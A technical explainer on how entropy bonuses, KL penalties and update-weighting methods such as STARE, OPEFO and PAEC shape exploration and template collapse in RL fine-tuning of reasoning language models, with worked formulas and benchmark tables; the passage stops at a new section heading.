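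The curve also cannot be used to rank algorithms. Yu and colleagues trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six objectives and found that ranking the objectives by entropy did not give the same order as ranking them by final accuracy.

### How a bonus can reward noise

A language model chooses from a very large vocabulary, so there are cheap ways to raise its entropy. Consider a 1,000-token response in which every position was deterministic. One way to add entropy is to move 1 per cent of the probability at each position to 100,000 unlikely tokens, spread evenly. The entropy per token becomes

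−0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln(0.01/100,000) ≈ 0.17 nats

If each token in a 1,000-token response independently has a 1% chance of being an unlikely one, the response contains ten unlikely tokens on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004.

Another way is to give the policy an even choice between two sensible continuations at one position in four and leave the rest deterministic. The average entropy is again about 0.17 nats per token (ln 2 divided by 4). The policy has 2²⁵⁰ possible responses, and none contains an unsuitable word. Both policies receive the same entropy bonus, because the bonus doesn't depend on whether the added alternatives suit the prompt.

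A model can sometimes recover from a stray token, but each one becomes part of the text from which it continues. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes how small errors at single steps accumulate in this way over a long generation.

Response length makes the coefficient hard to set. With α = 0.01, an extra 0.17 nats per token adds about 1.7 to the objective over 1,000 tokens, more than the 1 point for a correct answer. Averaging both the reward term and the bonus over tokens does not change this balance. The noisy policy's extra bonus exceeds the reward for a correct answer when α is above about 0.006 for 1,000 tokens, or about 0.002 for 3,000. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which at least doubles these thresholds. A coefficient that suits short answers can therefore be too large for long reasoning, although comparing these two end points does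 not show that training would move from one to the other.

### Results with a plain bonus

Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* that a small coefficient has little effect on entropy, while a large one can make it explode. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, a coefficient of 0.01 prevented the early collapse, but after about 400 steps entropy grew uncontrollably and responses became much longer.

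The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in per cent. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

| Training | Average accuracy, six tests | Pass@32, AIME 2024 | Pass@32, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5 | 59.8 | 38.4 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1 | 61.3 | 41.2 |
| Entropy bonus, α = 0.01 | 47.8 | 50.1 | 33.6 |

The model trained with the bonus had higher average accuracy than the one trained with standard GRPO. But on the four tests where Xu and colleagues measured pass@32, it had the lowest score of all the trained models, so more entropy came with fewer problems solved in 32 attempts. The exact gap is uncertain because the paper reports a pass@8 of 46.9 and a pass@16 of 43.9 for the same model on AIME 2024, and pass@k cannot fall as k rises when both are computed from one set of samples.

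Stray tokens at test time do not easily explain the loss, because during evaluation the researchers sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 70 per cent of the probability. This would have removed a 1 per cent tail. The bonus probably also interfered with what the policy learned, or worsened its choices among likely tokens.

In other comparisons, an entropy bonus made little difference. Zhang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on six mathematics tests and found an average accuracy of 32.6 per cent with a bonus and 32.3 per cent with DAPO. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37.5 and 37.3 per cent. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, found that a bonus gave a gain of 0.8 points over GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A plain bonus can therefore be harmless or slightly useful at a well-chosen strength, but none of these results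 shows that it preserved more correct solutions.

### Adding entropy only at certain positions

Much of a response leaves no real choice, such as the second half of a word or the digits of a copied number. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher entropy at words that direct the reasoning, including "first", "because" and "however", and in passages where the model checked or corrected itself. This suggests spending the bonus where the policy already hesitates between plausible continuations. (Other methods vary the coefficient with the difficulty of the prompt.)

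PAEC, or Position-Aware Entropy Calibration, does this in three steps:

1. At each position, keep only the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, and compute entropy among these.
2. Score the position by how evenly the probability is spread over the remaining tokens and by how close the top two are. Give positions with high scores more weight in the bonus.
3. Record the weighted entropy at the start of training, and add a penalty if it later falls below a fixed fraction of that value.

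The first step removes the incentive for noise. If one token has 99 per cent of the probability and the set share is lower than that, only that token is kept, so the measured entropy is zero however many unlikely tokens share the last 1 per cent.

With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Yang and colleagues measured the average accuracy of single responses and the accuracy of a majority vote over several. PAEC scored 41.6 per cent on the vote, against 37.0 for the plain bonus and 35.5 for GRPO. When they loosened the selection so that many more positions received weight, vote accuracy fell to 36.6, about the level of the plain bonus. Removing the entropy floor lowered it to 38.8, and removing the position weights lowered it to 38.3.

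The accuracy of single responses improved less, to 32.7 per cent, compared with 32.4 for the best rival method. Most of PAEC's lead over the plain bonus in the majority vote comes from about six problems on two 30-problem tests, so the evidence is weak. A more accurate vote at nearly the same average accuracy is consistent with the policy's errors becoming more scattered, or its successes covering more problems, but it doesn't show that the policy used more methods on any one problem.

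*Reasoning with Exploration* instead adds an entropy term to each token's advantage. The term is the smaller of α · H and |A|/κ, where H is the policy's entropy at that token and κ is greater than 1. The method treats H as a constant when computing the gradient, so the term does not directly push the policy to become more uncertain. It gives extra reinforcement to tokens chosen when the policy was uncertain, and the cap of |A|/κ prevents a token in a wrong response from getting a positive advantage.

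High entropy can also accompany mistakes. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) examined a 4-billion-parameter model's failed attempts at tasks in a computer terminal, after annotators had marked the passages that caused each failure. Of these passages, 72 per cent lay among the fifth of positions with the highest entropy, compared with 20 per cent of random passages of the same length. The choice matters at high-entropy positions, and the alternatives there include mistakes. Selecting positions by entropy therefore narrows the search for useful variety but cannot separate good alternatives from bad ones.

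### Controlling entropy through the updates

STARE needs no entropy term in the objective. It uses the table of four cases above and strengthens one of them, the reinforcement of unlikely tokens in successful responses. The default version adds three steps to each GRPO update:

1. Measure the average token entropy of the batch. If it is at least 0.3 nats, run GRPO unchanged.
2. If it is lower, take all tokens from responses with a positive advantage and select the 10 per cent to which the policy gave the lowest probability.
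3. Multiply the advantages of the selected tokens by 1.1, and leave all the others alone.

Such a small change can be enough because the effects in a batch nearly cancel. Suppose the unlikely tokens in successful responses would raise entropy by 100 units and everything else would lower it by 103. Multiplying the first group's effect by 1.03 brings the total to zero, and multiplying it by 1.1 raises entropy by 7. With the entropy check off, Luo, Sun and colleagues found that a multiplier of 1.01 slowed the collapse, multipliers from 1.05 upwards made entropy grow steadily, and multipliers of 2 or more made it diverge. The steady growth was also harmful, because entropy settled at a level that hindered learning. With the check on, every multiplier from 1.05 to 1.5 kept entropy near the target.

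Selecting tokens by low probability is an approximation, because the exact boundary between tokens that raise entropy and those that lower it depends on the whole distribution at each position. About 60 per cent of the selected tokens were on the correct side of the boundary early in training, and about 95 per cent were later.

Unlike an entropy bonus, STARE only amplifies reinforcement that the reward has already provided. It does not boost the 100,000 unlikely tokens in the earlier example unless they appear in a successful response. A stray word in a response that is correct by luck does receive the multiplier, but if such words usually make answers wrong, they will also appear in wrong responses and receive negative advantages there.

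On six mathematics tests, STARE raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 54.4 per cent, compared with 49.1 per cent for the researchers' own GRPO baseline. The gains were 5.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. Pass@32 on AIME stayed above the baseline's throughout the long training run of the 7-billion-parameter model, so the extra entropy did produce useful alternatives. The GRPO baseline is the fairest comparison because many of the other methods' scores were copied from earlier papers.

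Xu and colleagues use both sides of the balance. Their method, OPEFO, estimates how much each token's update would raise or lower entropy, adds up the two totals, and computes

λ = (total decrease − total increase) / (total decrease + total increase)

OPEFO multiplies the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ, so that the estimated total increase and decrease in entropy cancel. If the estimated decrease is 103 and the increase is 100, λ is about 0.015. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OPEFO reached an average accuracy of 52.4 per cent, compared with 50.1 for GRPO with one update per batch. Its pass@32 on AIME 2024 was 62.4, compared with 61.3 for the same baseline.

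OPEFO's estimates come from a different formula, which replaces Φ(p) with (1 − p)²(ln p + H). If all four fruits in the example had the same advantage of +1, the average update would be zero and entropy would not change, yet this formula predicts an average rise of 0.125. It exaggerates the effect of unlikely tokens, so balancing the estimates does not balance the true changes. The method may still help because it strengthens roughly the right updates. In the paper's test of the method's components, the row for GRPO with one update per batch repeats the scores of standard GRPO, which makes a fixed λ of 0.001 appear to improve accuracy from 45.5 to 49.8 per cent. The main results give 50.1 per cent for GRPO with one update per batch, and the fixed λ does not improve on that.

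Zhang and colleagues show why a method should not simply remove the updates that lower entropy. Keeping only the updates that raise entropy kept it high but lowered the reward. Keeping only those that lower entropy improved the reward quickly at first, but then exploration shrank and progress weakened. Their method, PAPO, keeps both kinds and gives more weight to the updates that raise entropy when entropy is falling fast. Its average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 33.6 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter model and 39.0 per cent with a 14-billion-parameter model, which was 1.4 and 1.7 points higher than DAPO's.

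### Which entropy a policy loses

The four kinds of update determine whether entropy rises or falls, but not whether the lost alternatives were worth keeping. Yu and colleagues separate the entropy of whole responses Y to a prompt x by whether the answer is right:

H(Y|x) = H(R|x) + p₊ · H(Y|right) + p₋ · H(Y|wrong)

Suppose a policy is right half the time, with two equally likely correct solutions and 1,024 equally likely wrong responses. Its entropy is 6.5 bits: 1 bit for whether the response is right, 0.5 bits for which solution it gives (1 bit, half the time), and 5 bits for which wrong response it gives (10 bits, half the time). If training removes every wrong response and leaves the two solutions equally likely, entropy falls to 1 bit. If training then removes one of the solutions, entropy falls to zero. Eliminating errors therefore accounts for 5.5 bits of the fall, and losing a solution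 for 1 bit. A policy that was always wrong, in 1,024 equally likely ways, would have higher entropy than any of these, at 10 bits.

Yu and colleagues had a model group valid correct responses by method, to separate differences of method from differences of wording, and checked its grouping against human judgments. They then computed the effective number of methods, which is the exponential of the entropy over the groups, and compared it with its value before RL.

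The table shows some of their results, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Cui and colleagues proposed Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which restrain the few token updates with the largest covariance by clipping and by a KL penalty, respectively. GTPO limits the entropy growth that can follow from penalising responses the model was confident about.

| Training | Accuracy | Pass@64 | Methods retained |
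|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 92.8 | 100 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 93.0 | 94.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| KL-Cov | 62.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 |
| GTPO | 61.0 | 85.6 | 83.7 |

GTPO's entropy was close to zero after a quarter of the training. GTPO still improved accuracy by more than 12 points, but it lost the most methods and solved fewer problems than the untrained model with 64 attempts at each. Clip-Cov also ended with one of the lowest entropies, yet it had the best accuracy and kept most of the methods. KL-Cov had more entropy late in training than Clip-Cov, but it was less accurate and kept slightly fewer methods. Low entropy therefore occurred both in the run that lost the most methods and in one that lost few.

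Yu and colleagues compared right and wrong responses to the same questions and found that average token entropy was higher in the wrong ones for all 12 models shown, and clearly higher for 10. This average measures how uncertain the policy was about each token in the wrong responses, not how many different errors it could make. Still, the result means that raising average token entropy can preserve uncertainty in failed attempts.

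Models that retained more methods tended to have higher pass@64, with rank correlations of 0.81 across six trained 3-billion-parameter models and 1.0 across five 7-billion-parameter ones. The sample is small, and the researchers call the link exploratory. They trained each model once, with a method that changes only a small set of added weights, so differences of a few points in accuracy could be due to chance. The difference between GTPO and Clip-Cov is larger and so more convincing. Low entropy also did not prevent instability. The 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov run failed between steps 3,600 and 4,000, when its responses grew to the length limit and almost never reached a final answer.

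### When lower entropy improves accuracy

In many experiments entropy falls while accuracy rises, and sometimes models are deliberately trained to lower entropy. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), Prabhudesai and colleagues improved models' reasoning by training them on confidence instead of correct answers. This can work because a model's most common answer is often right.

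Out of ten problems, a model might answer seven correctly 60 per cent of the time. On the other three, it might give the right answer 20 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 50 per cent of the time. Its average accuracy would be 48 per cent and its pass@16 about 99 per cent. If training made it always give its most common answer to each problem, both figures would be 70 per cent. Lower entropy would have raised accuracy by 22 points without the model learning anything new, but the model would no longer solve the other three problems.

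The same model would be completely certain of its answers but get three out of ten wrong. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found this pattern in practice, with confidence matching accuracy less well when entropy collapse was more severe.

A fall in entropy can also reflect real learning. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) traced the early gains in mathematics training to falling entropy in wrong responses. Later gains depended on reinforcing high-entropy tokens in responses that were otherwise predictable to the model, especially tokens near the end of a response. This is consistent with the success of methods that let entropy fall at first and then protect it, such as PAEC, which uses an entropy floor, and STARE, which uses an entropy target.

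Yet *PaperGuide* (2026), a study of small models that answer questions by reading scientific papers, describes the same early sign as a failure. In one run, entropy fell in wrong answers and rose in right ones, which the researchers interpreted as the model growing more confident in its errors.

The two readings are compatible, because the entropy of wrong responses is measured only on responses that are still wrong. If training corrects the high-entropy mistakes first, the average entropy of the remaining mistakes falls even though no response has become worse. If the number of wrong responses has not changed, the fall means that the policy has become more confident in its mistakes. A developer can distinguish these cases by sampling responses to the same prompts before and after training and counting both the wrong responses and the distinct correct methods. If wrong responses have become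 rare and the correct methods remain, a bonus that restores the old entropy would mostly bring back errors.

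## Do the regularisers press equally on every prompt?

Most training recipes use the same KL and entropy coefficients for every prompt, but the two terms' influence on the update varies between prompts. The policy learns from rewards on problems that it solves only some of the time. When every attempt at a problem earns the same reward, the policy learns nothing from the rewards, and the regularisers can make up the whole update.

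"Equal pressure" can mean an equal coefficient, an equal gradient or an equal share of the update. A shared coefficient β weighs divergence against reward in the same way on every prompt. With rewards of 1 and 0, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective multiplies the initial odds of success by exp(1/β) on every prompt. The size of the regularisers' gradient can still differ between prompts. Even a gradient of the same size may make up a small part of the update on one prompt and all of it on another.

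A shared β can also act unevenly because tasks reward success on different scales. In *RAGEN-2*, by Wang and colleagues, completing a Sokoban puzzle (pushing boxes onto target squares) earns 10 points, and a correct first answer to a mathematics question earns 1. Unless the algorithm rescales the rewards, the same β is ten times weaker relative to the reward for success in Sokoban than in mathematics.

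### Gradients sorted by reward variance

Wang and colleagues sorted training prompts by reward variance, the variance of rewards among responses to the same prompt, and split them into six equal-sized groups. For each group, they measured the sizes of the gradient from the rewards (the task gradient) and the combined gradient from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. The task gradient grew steadily from the lowest-variance group to the highest, while the regularisers' gradient was about the same in all six. Both patterns appeared under two RL algorithms.

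Wang and colleagues conclude that the regularisers dominate the update on low-variance prompts. They think this causes template collapse, in which reasoning stays varied but no longer depends on the prompt.

The paper gives two accounts of the task gradients on the lowest-variance prompts. They nearly vanish according to the main text, but according to the plot's caption they remain substantial and carry almost no useful signal. If the caption is right, much of the update on these prompts is noise from the rewards, and the regularisers' share is smaller than the main text implies.

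Such noise could arise in Sokoban because the game subtracts 0.1 points for each action, so two failed attempts of different lengths earn slightly different rewards. PPO can also produce non-zero advantages when all rewards are equal, because it compares them with a network's prediction, which may be wrong. These errors cancel over many samples but not within one batch.

The size of the regularisers' gradient depends on their coefficients, and the entropy coefficient in these experiments was 0.001. For the same policy, multiplying both the KL and entropy coefficients by ten would multiply the regularisers' gradient by ten, so the variance at which it overtakes the rewards' gradient will differ between training recipes.

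### Why low variance weakens the task gradient

For a given prompt, let A(y) be the reward of response y minus the policy's average reward on that prompt, and let s(y) be the gradient of log π(y|x). The task gradient is the average of A(y) · s(y) over the policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of an average product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes:

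‖g_task‖ ≤ √E[A²] · √E[‖s‖²]

E[A²] is the reward variance, so the task gradient is at most the standard deviation of the rewards times a factor C = √E[‖s‖²]. Writing g_reg for the regularisers' gradient, their share of the update is

‖g_reg‖ / (‖g_reg‖ + ‖g_task‖) ≥ ‖g_reg‖ / (‖g_reg‖ + C · √variance)

If g_reg and C stay the same while the variance falls towards zero, the regularisers' share approaches 100 per cent.

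The bound only limits how large the task gradient can be. For example, rewards assigned at random have a high variance, but their average gradient is zero because they don't depend on the response. C also differs between prompts because it depends on how long and how random the responses are.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) connected reward variance with weak gradients before *RAGEN-2* did. It proved that a prompt's expected gradient is close to zero when the standard deviation of its rewards is small, whether the average reward is high or low, so the policy learns as little from a problem it always fails as from one it always solves. The paper extends the result to PPO and explains why Adam, the usual optimiser, does not correct this. Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so low-variance prompts still contribute little compared with the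 others.

### An example with 16 attempts

Suppose the policy answers each prompt 16 times and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a prompt that it solves half the time, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.5, and practically every group of 16 contains both right and wrong answers. On a prompt that it solves 2 per cent of the time, the standard deviation is √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14. About 72 per cent of groups (0.98¹⁶) then contain no right answer, and another 24 per cent contain exactly one.

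When every response in a group fails, every advantage is zero, so only the regularisers move the model. The same happens when every response is right, which is the case in 72 per cent of groups for a policy that succeeds 98 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues found that the number of prompts with zero variance in reward rose during training as the policy improved. The regularisers can therefore gain influence late in a run even if their coefficients never change.

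Recipes with neither regulariser don't have this problem, because a prompt whose sampled responses all get the same reward adds nothing to the update. The policy's responses to that prompt may still change, because updates from other prompts alter the same weights.

Low reward variance slows learning, but it does not necessarily limit how much a prompt can gain. Cohen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gain in average reward between the reference model and the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. With rewards of 1 and 0, this bound is the reference model's reward variance times 1 − exp(−1/β). At β = 0.1, it guarantees a gain of 0.25 on a prompt with a 50 per cent success rate and only 0.02 on one with a 2 per cent rate. The actual gains at the optimum are 0.50 and 0.98, so the prompt with the smaller guarantee has much more to gain. However, that optimum is difficult to reach when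 most groups contain no success to reinforce.

### What GRPO's division does

The argument so far leaves out GRPO's division of the advantages by the group's standard deviation, σ, which does not apply to the KL penalty. For a single group, the objective in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) has the form

(reward − mean) / σ − β · KL

If σ is held fixed, multiplying the whole expression by σ does not change which policy is best, and gives

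reward − mean − βσ · KL

The effective penalty on that prompt, relative to the original rewards, is therefore βσ. In a group with eight successes out of 16, σ is 0.5 and the effective penalty is 0.5β. With one success, these fall to 0.24 and 0.24β. GRPO thus weakens the penalty on low-variance prompts, provided the rewards in the group are not all equal. The effective coefficient of an entropy bonus outside the advantage likewise changes from α to ασ.

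When all responses in a group get the same reward, σ is zero, so this conversion does not apply and the KL penalty acts with its full coefficient β. A hard prompt under GRPO therefore gets many updates from the regularisers alone and a few in which the reward has more weight than usual.

The table compares average effects over many groups of 16. The policy is very simple, with one adjustable logit per prompt that sets the probability of a right answer. The regularisers' gradient is assumed to be 0.01 on both prompts.

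| | 50% success rate | 2% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with equal rewards | 0.003% | 72% |
| Average task gradient, undivided | 0.234 | 0.018 |
| Average task gradient, divided by σ | 0.484 | 0.071 |
| Regularisers' share, undivided | 4% | 35% |
| Regularisers' share, divided by σ | 2% | 12% |

Division reduces the gap between the two task gradients from about thirteenfold to about sevenfold. The regularisers still have a larger share on the hard prompt, but by a smaller margin.

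Division also causes problems when rewards contain random errors, for example because the environment sometimes fails to carry out the agent's chosen action. Wang and colleagues prove that the error in GRPO's gradient estimate has a lower bound proportional to the ratio of this noise's variance to the total reward variance. GRPO can therefore turn a small accidental difference in reward into a full-sized update on a prompt whose rewards vary little. When an exact verifier checks a fixed answer, there is no such noise and the bound is zero.

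### Is the regularisers' gradient really flat?

The table assumes a fixed gradient from the regularisers, but their formulas do not guarantee one. Suppose a policy chooses between two options and the reference model picks the first 80 per cent of the time. The sizes of the two gradients, with respect to the difference between the options' logits and with both coefficients set to 1, are:

| Policy's probability of the first option | Entropy gradient | KL gradient |
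|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.347 |
| 80% | 0.222 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.198 | 0.073 |
| 99% | 0.045 | 0.032 |
| 99.99% | 0.0009 | 0.0008 |

The KL gradient is zero when the policy matches the reference model, and the entropy gradient is zero when the options are equally likely. Both gradients also become very small when the policy puts almost all its probability on one option, so neither regulariser does much to restore an option that has nearly disappeared.

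Now suppose the first option is the right answer, with a reward of 1 and probability p. The task gradient before any division is p(1 − p), and the KL gradient is β · p(1 − p) times the distance from the reference model in log-odds. The factor p(1 − p) cancels from their ratio. In this simple case, the KL penalty's share therefore depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and low reward variance does not increase it.

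Dividing by σ even gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty in this case. Averaged over all groups of 16 responses, including those with no success, GRPO weights the penalty against the reward as if the rewards were undivided and the penalty coefficient were about 0.52β at a 50 per cent success rate and 0.28β at 2 per cent.

Real responses differ from this case because they contain many choices that do not affect the reward, such as the wording of an explanation. Even on a problem that the policy always fails, its wording can vary and drift from the reference model's, and the regularisers act on both changes. This could explain why the regularisers' gradient hardly depended on reward variance in *RAGEN-2*. The data are consistent with this explanation, since reward variance had rank correlations of only −0.14 with entropy and 0.12 with response length. Where hard problems also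 produce much longer or more uncertain responses, the gradient may vary with reward variance.

The flat line also combines the gradients of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. On some prompts these push in opposite directions and partly cancel, so each could vary even though their total is constant. The size of a gradient also does not show whether it makes the responses to different prompts more alike. The measurement therefore describes one set of training runs and does not establish a general law.

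A KL penalty can also strongly constrain the policy while its gradient is small. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, describes a test by the developers of Skywork-OR1 on a 7-billion-parameter model. With a KL loss, the policy's divergence from the reference model fell quickly towards zero, and its score on the 2024 AIME competition then improved little. The penalty's gradient is almost zero when the policy is this close to the reference model, but it grows if the policy moves away, which keeps the policy close.

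### The placement of the penalty and the length of responses

Putting the KL penalty in the reward, as Shah and colleagues did in their most accurate runs, makes it part of the advantage. *ARES* (2025), a paper on reasoning with images and text, argues that this makes the advantages noisier, and it recommends a KL loss with its own weight for each token. If S is a response's score before the penalty and K is its estimated KL, the variance of the combined score is

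Var(S) + β² · Var(K) − 2β · Cov(S, K)

This can be lower than the original variance only if the responses that score well also tend to be further from the reference model.

The effect is more extreme when GRPO then divides by the standard deviation. In a group where every answer is wrong, the rewards differ only because of the KL estimates. The standard deviation of the rewards is β times that of K, so dividing by it cancels β, and the advantages have a standard deviation of 1 however small β is.

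For example, if β is 0.001 and K varies between responses with a standard deviation of 5 nats, these differences contribute about 0.01 to the advantages when half the answers are right, but 1 when none are. Dr. GRPO avoids this problem because it does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The weight of each token can also vary between prompts because their responses differ in length. The GRPO formula in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* averages both the reward term and the KL term over each response's tokens, so a token in a 10,000-token response has a tenth of the weight of one in a 1,000-token response. As with an entropy bonus, the averaging leaves the balance between the two terms unchanged. Code that averages over all tokens in the batch instead gives each token the same weight, so long responses have more influence on the update.

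The balance does change when the code sums the KL penalty over the response and includes it in the reward. In *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard*, Luo and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 1,479 tokens on grade-school mathematics and 10,382 on AIME 2024. At the earlier example's 0.05 nats per token and β = 0.001, the penalty would be 0.07 points on the easier problems and 0.52 on the harder ones, while a correct answer would still receive a reward of 1. A shared coefficient would penalise long reasoning most, often on the problems that need it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* cites a related finding from Open-Reasoner-Zero, where a KL term significantly limited growth in response length.

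### Changing the coefficient from prompt to prompt

A shared coefficient does not produce equal pressure on every prompt, so some researchers vary it. Luo and colleagues wanted to shorten a model's reasoning without losing accuracy on hard problems. Penalising length made the policy less random, so they concentrated the entropy bonus on the questions where they thought exploration mattered most.

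Their method keeps a running estimate of the model's accuracy on each question. The estimate moves 20 per cent of the way towards the latest result when accuracy improves, and 5 per cent of the way when it does not. A question counts as hard if its estimate is below the average for the training set. One version of the method gives hard questions five times the usual entropy coefficient. Another adds the entropy term from *Reasoning with Exploration* to the advantages, but only on hard questions. Neither version divides advantages by σ, so the effect described above does not alter the chosen coefficients.

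The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems and compared it with a model trained with an existing length penalty. Accuracy is averaged over 16 attempts, and all figures except token counts are percentages.

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | AIME 2024 pass@16 | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 10,382 | 80.0 | 36.7 | 63.3 |
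| Length penalty only | 50.2 | 9,517 | 76.7 | 35.6 | 63.3 |
| Entropy term in the advantage, hard questions only | 53.5 | 7,543 | 80.0 | 37.1 | 63.3 |
| Fivefold bonus on hard questions | 53.8 | 6,824 | 80.0 | 36.3 | 70.0 |

Both versions shortened the responses considerably and kept accuracy close to the original model's or above it. The evidence on pass@16 is weaker. Luo and colleagues state that the length penalty alone consistently lowers pass@16, but the score was unchanged on three of their six tests. On AIME 2024 the difference was one problem out of 30, and on AIME 2025 the fivefold bonus led by two problems.

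The main experiments also lack a model trained with the same bonus on every question. The new method used a different length penalty as well, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from the uneven bonus.

The formula for the fivefold bonus multiplies the coefficient by cos(πt/T), where t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. As printed, this makes the coefficient negative in the second half of training, so the bonus becomes a penalty on randomness, again five times as strong on hard questions. The usual cosine schedule ends at zero instead. Entropy rose early in training and fell later, which fits either schedule.

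Giving hard questions a larger bonus conflicts with *RAGEN-2* mainly on questions that the model almost never solves. *RAGEN-2* would predict that stronger regularisers do harm where rewards carry little signal, and the rewards for these questions barely vary. Extra randomness might lead to a first success on them, or it might only make the wrong answers more varied. Other hard questions can have high reward variance. If the average accuracy is 60 per cent, a question that the model solves 40 per cent of the time counts as hard, but its reward has a standard deviation of 0.49, close to the maximum.

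Adaptive Entropy Regularization (AER) also adjusts the entropy coefficient by difficulty. Yang and colleagues compared it with a uniform bonus by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with each method on the same budget. AER reached an average majority-vote accuracy of 38.7 per cent on five mathematics tests, against 37.0 for the uniform bonus. Two or three more correct answers on one of the 30-problem tests would produce that difference. AER also changes the overall coefficient during training to keep entropy near a target, so the adjustment for difficulty may not explain even this small gain.

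Other methods vary the KL penalty instead. *GuirlVG* (2025), which trains models to locate elements on a computer screen, multiplies β by each response's reward as a fraction of the maximum possible. The idea is that highly rewarded responses are the most likely to move the policy too far, but the ordinary penalty may stay small on them if the reference model already gives them high probability.

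With rewards of 1 and 0, this rule applies the full penalty to right answers and none to wrong ones. A prompt with a 2 per cent success rate therefore has an average coefficient of 0.02β. A group with only wrong answers produces no KL gradient, which is almost the reverse of the situation in *RAGEN-2*. The full penalty applies when every answer is right, so the policy stays close to the reference model on problems it has already mastered.

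*GuirlVG* reports that performance was highly sensitive to β and was best with the reward-based factor. KAPPO, the pass@k method of Matrenok and colleagues, likewise uses a larger KL coefficient where the policy succeeds more often. Both methods loosen the KL penalty on hard prompts, so the policy can change more on them. But if all 16 responses in a group fail, the policy still gets no reward signal about how to succeed.

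## Can responses stay varied while no longer depending on the prompt?

Wang and colleagues report that language-model agents drift towards template collapse during RL, in which their reasoning stays varied but no longer depends on the prompt. A developer who monitors only entropy could miss the collapse. In a summary for general readers, Wang and colleagues compare the collapsed agent to a student who memorises a fill-in-the-blank essay and uses it for every question.

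### An example from Sokoban

In Sokoban, the agent receives a grid of walls, boxes and targets, writes some reasoning, and then lists its moves. It can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Reasoning is input-driven if it changes with the board and templated if it is nearly the same on every board.

A trace in RAGEN's *Sokoban Environment*, a documentation page for the software that Wang and colleagues built on, illustrates the difference. The box is directly to the left of the target, and the agent is directly above the target. Reasoning based on the board might be "The box is one square left of the target, so I need to get to its left side and push right." The agent instead wrote "Pushing boxes through walls is forbidden", and then tried to push the box down into a wall. On its next turn, it wrote "Move towards the wall to avoid obstacles" and solved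 the puzzle in three moves.

Both of the agent's sentences would fit almost any Sokoban board. The page does not present the trace as a case of collapse, and showing collapse would require comparing the agent's reasoning across many boards. The trace also shows that an agent's moves can suit the board even when its reasoning is generic.

### Scoring each piece of reasoning under every prompt

The mutual information I(X;Z) is too expensive to compute exactly, because it involves every text the policy could write. Wang and colleagues estimate it by checking how well the policy's own probabilities identify the prompt behind each piece of reasoning. Wang, Gui and colleagues, in *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier presentation of the same work, describe this as a search problem in which the reasoning is the query and its source prompt is the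 item to find. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the P prompts in a training batch and the pieces of reasoning that the policy wrote for each.
2. Pair every piece of reasoning with every prompt, and compute the log-probability that the policy gives to that exact text after that prompt.
3. For each piece z, written for prompt xᵢ, compare the value under its true prompt with the value under an equal mixture of all P prompts.
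4. Count how often the true prompt gives the highest probability of all. This share is the retrieval accuracy.

The comparison in step 3 is

d(z) = (1/|z|) · [ log π(z|xᵢ) − log( (1/P) · Σⱼ π(z|xⱼ) ) ]

where |z| is the number of tokens. The average of d(z) over the batch is the estimate of input dependence. If the reasoning does not depend on the prompt at all, every prompt gives the same probability, d(z) is zero, and retrieval accuracy falls to chance. Chance is 1/P, which is 1.56 per cent for 64 prompts and 12.5 per cent for the eight prompts per batch in the main runs.

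Suppose a 100-token piece of reasoning has a log-probability of −50 nats under its true prompt and −53 under each of seven others. Averaging the probability over all eight prompts gives a log-probability of −51.78, which is 1.78 nats below the true prompt's, or about 0.018 per token. If the seven other prompts gave −50.1 instead, the difference would be only 0.09 nats. Both cases count as correct in retrieval accuracy. Over many samples, though, a leading prompt that is 3 nats ahead of the rest is the true one 74 per cent of the time, while one that is 0.1 nats ahead is the true one only 14 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

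Wang and colleagues state that the method needs no additional model or inference pass. The method generates no new text, but pairing each of 128 pieces of reasoning with each of eight prompts gives 1,024 pairs. Sampling provides the probabilities for only 128 of them, so the policy still has to process the other 896.

They also define several variants. Some use only the agent's first turn, while others sample from all its turns. The z-score variants divide the difference by the standard deviation of the mixture scores, computed over the current batch or as a running average. A z-score is therefore not in bits or nats, and it can rise because the standard deviation falls.

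### What can raise or lower the score

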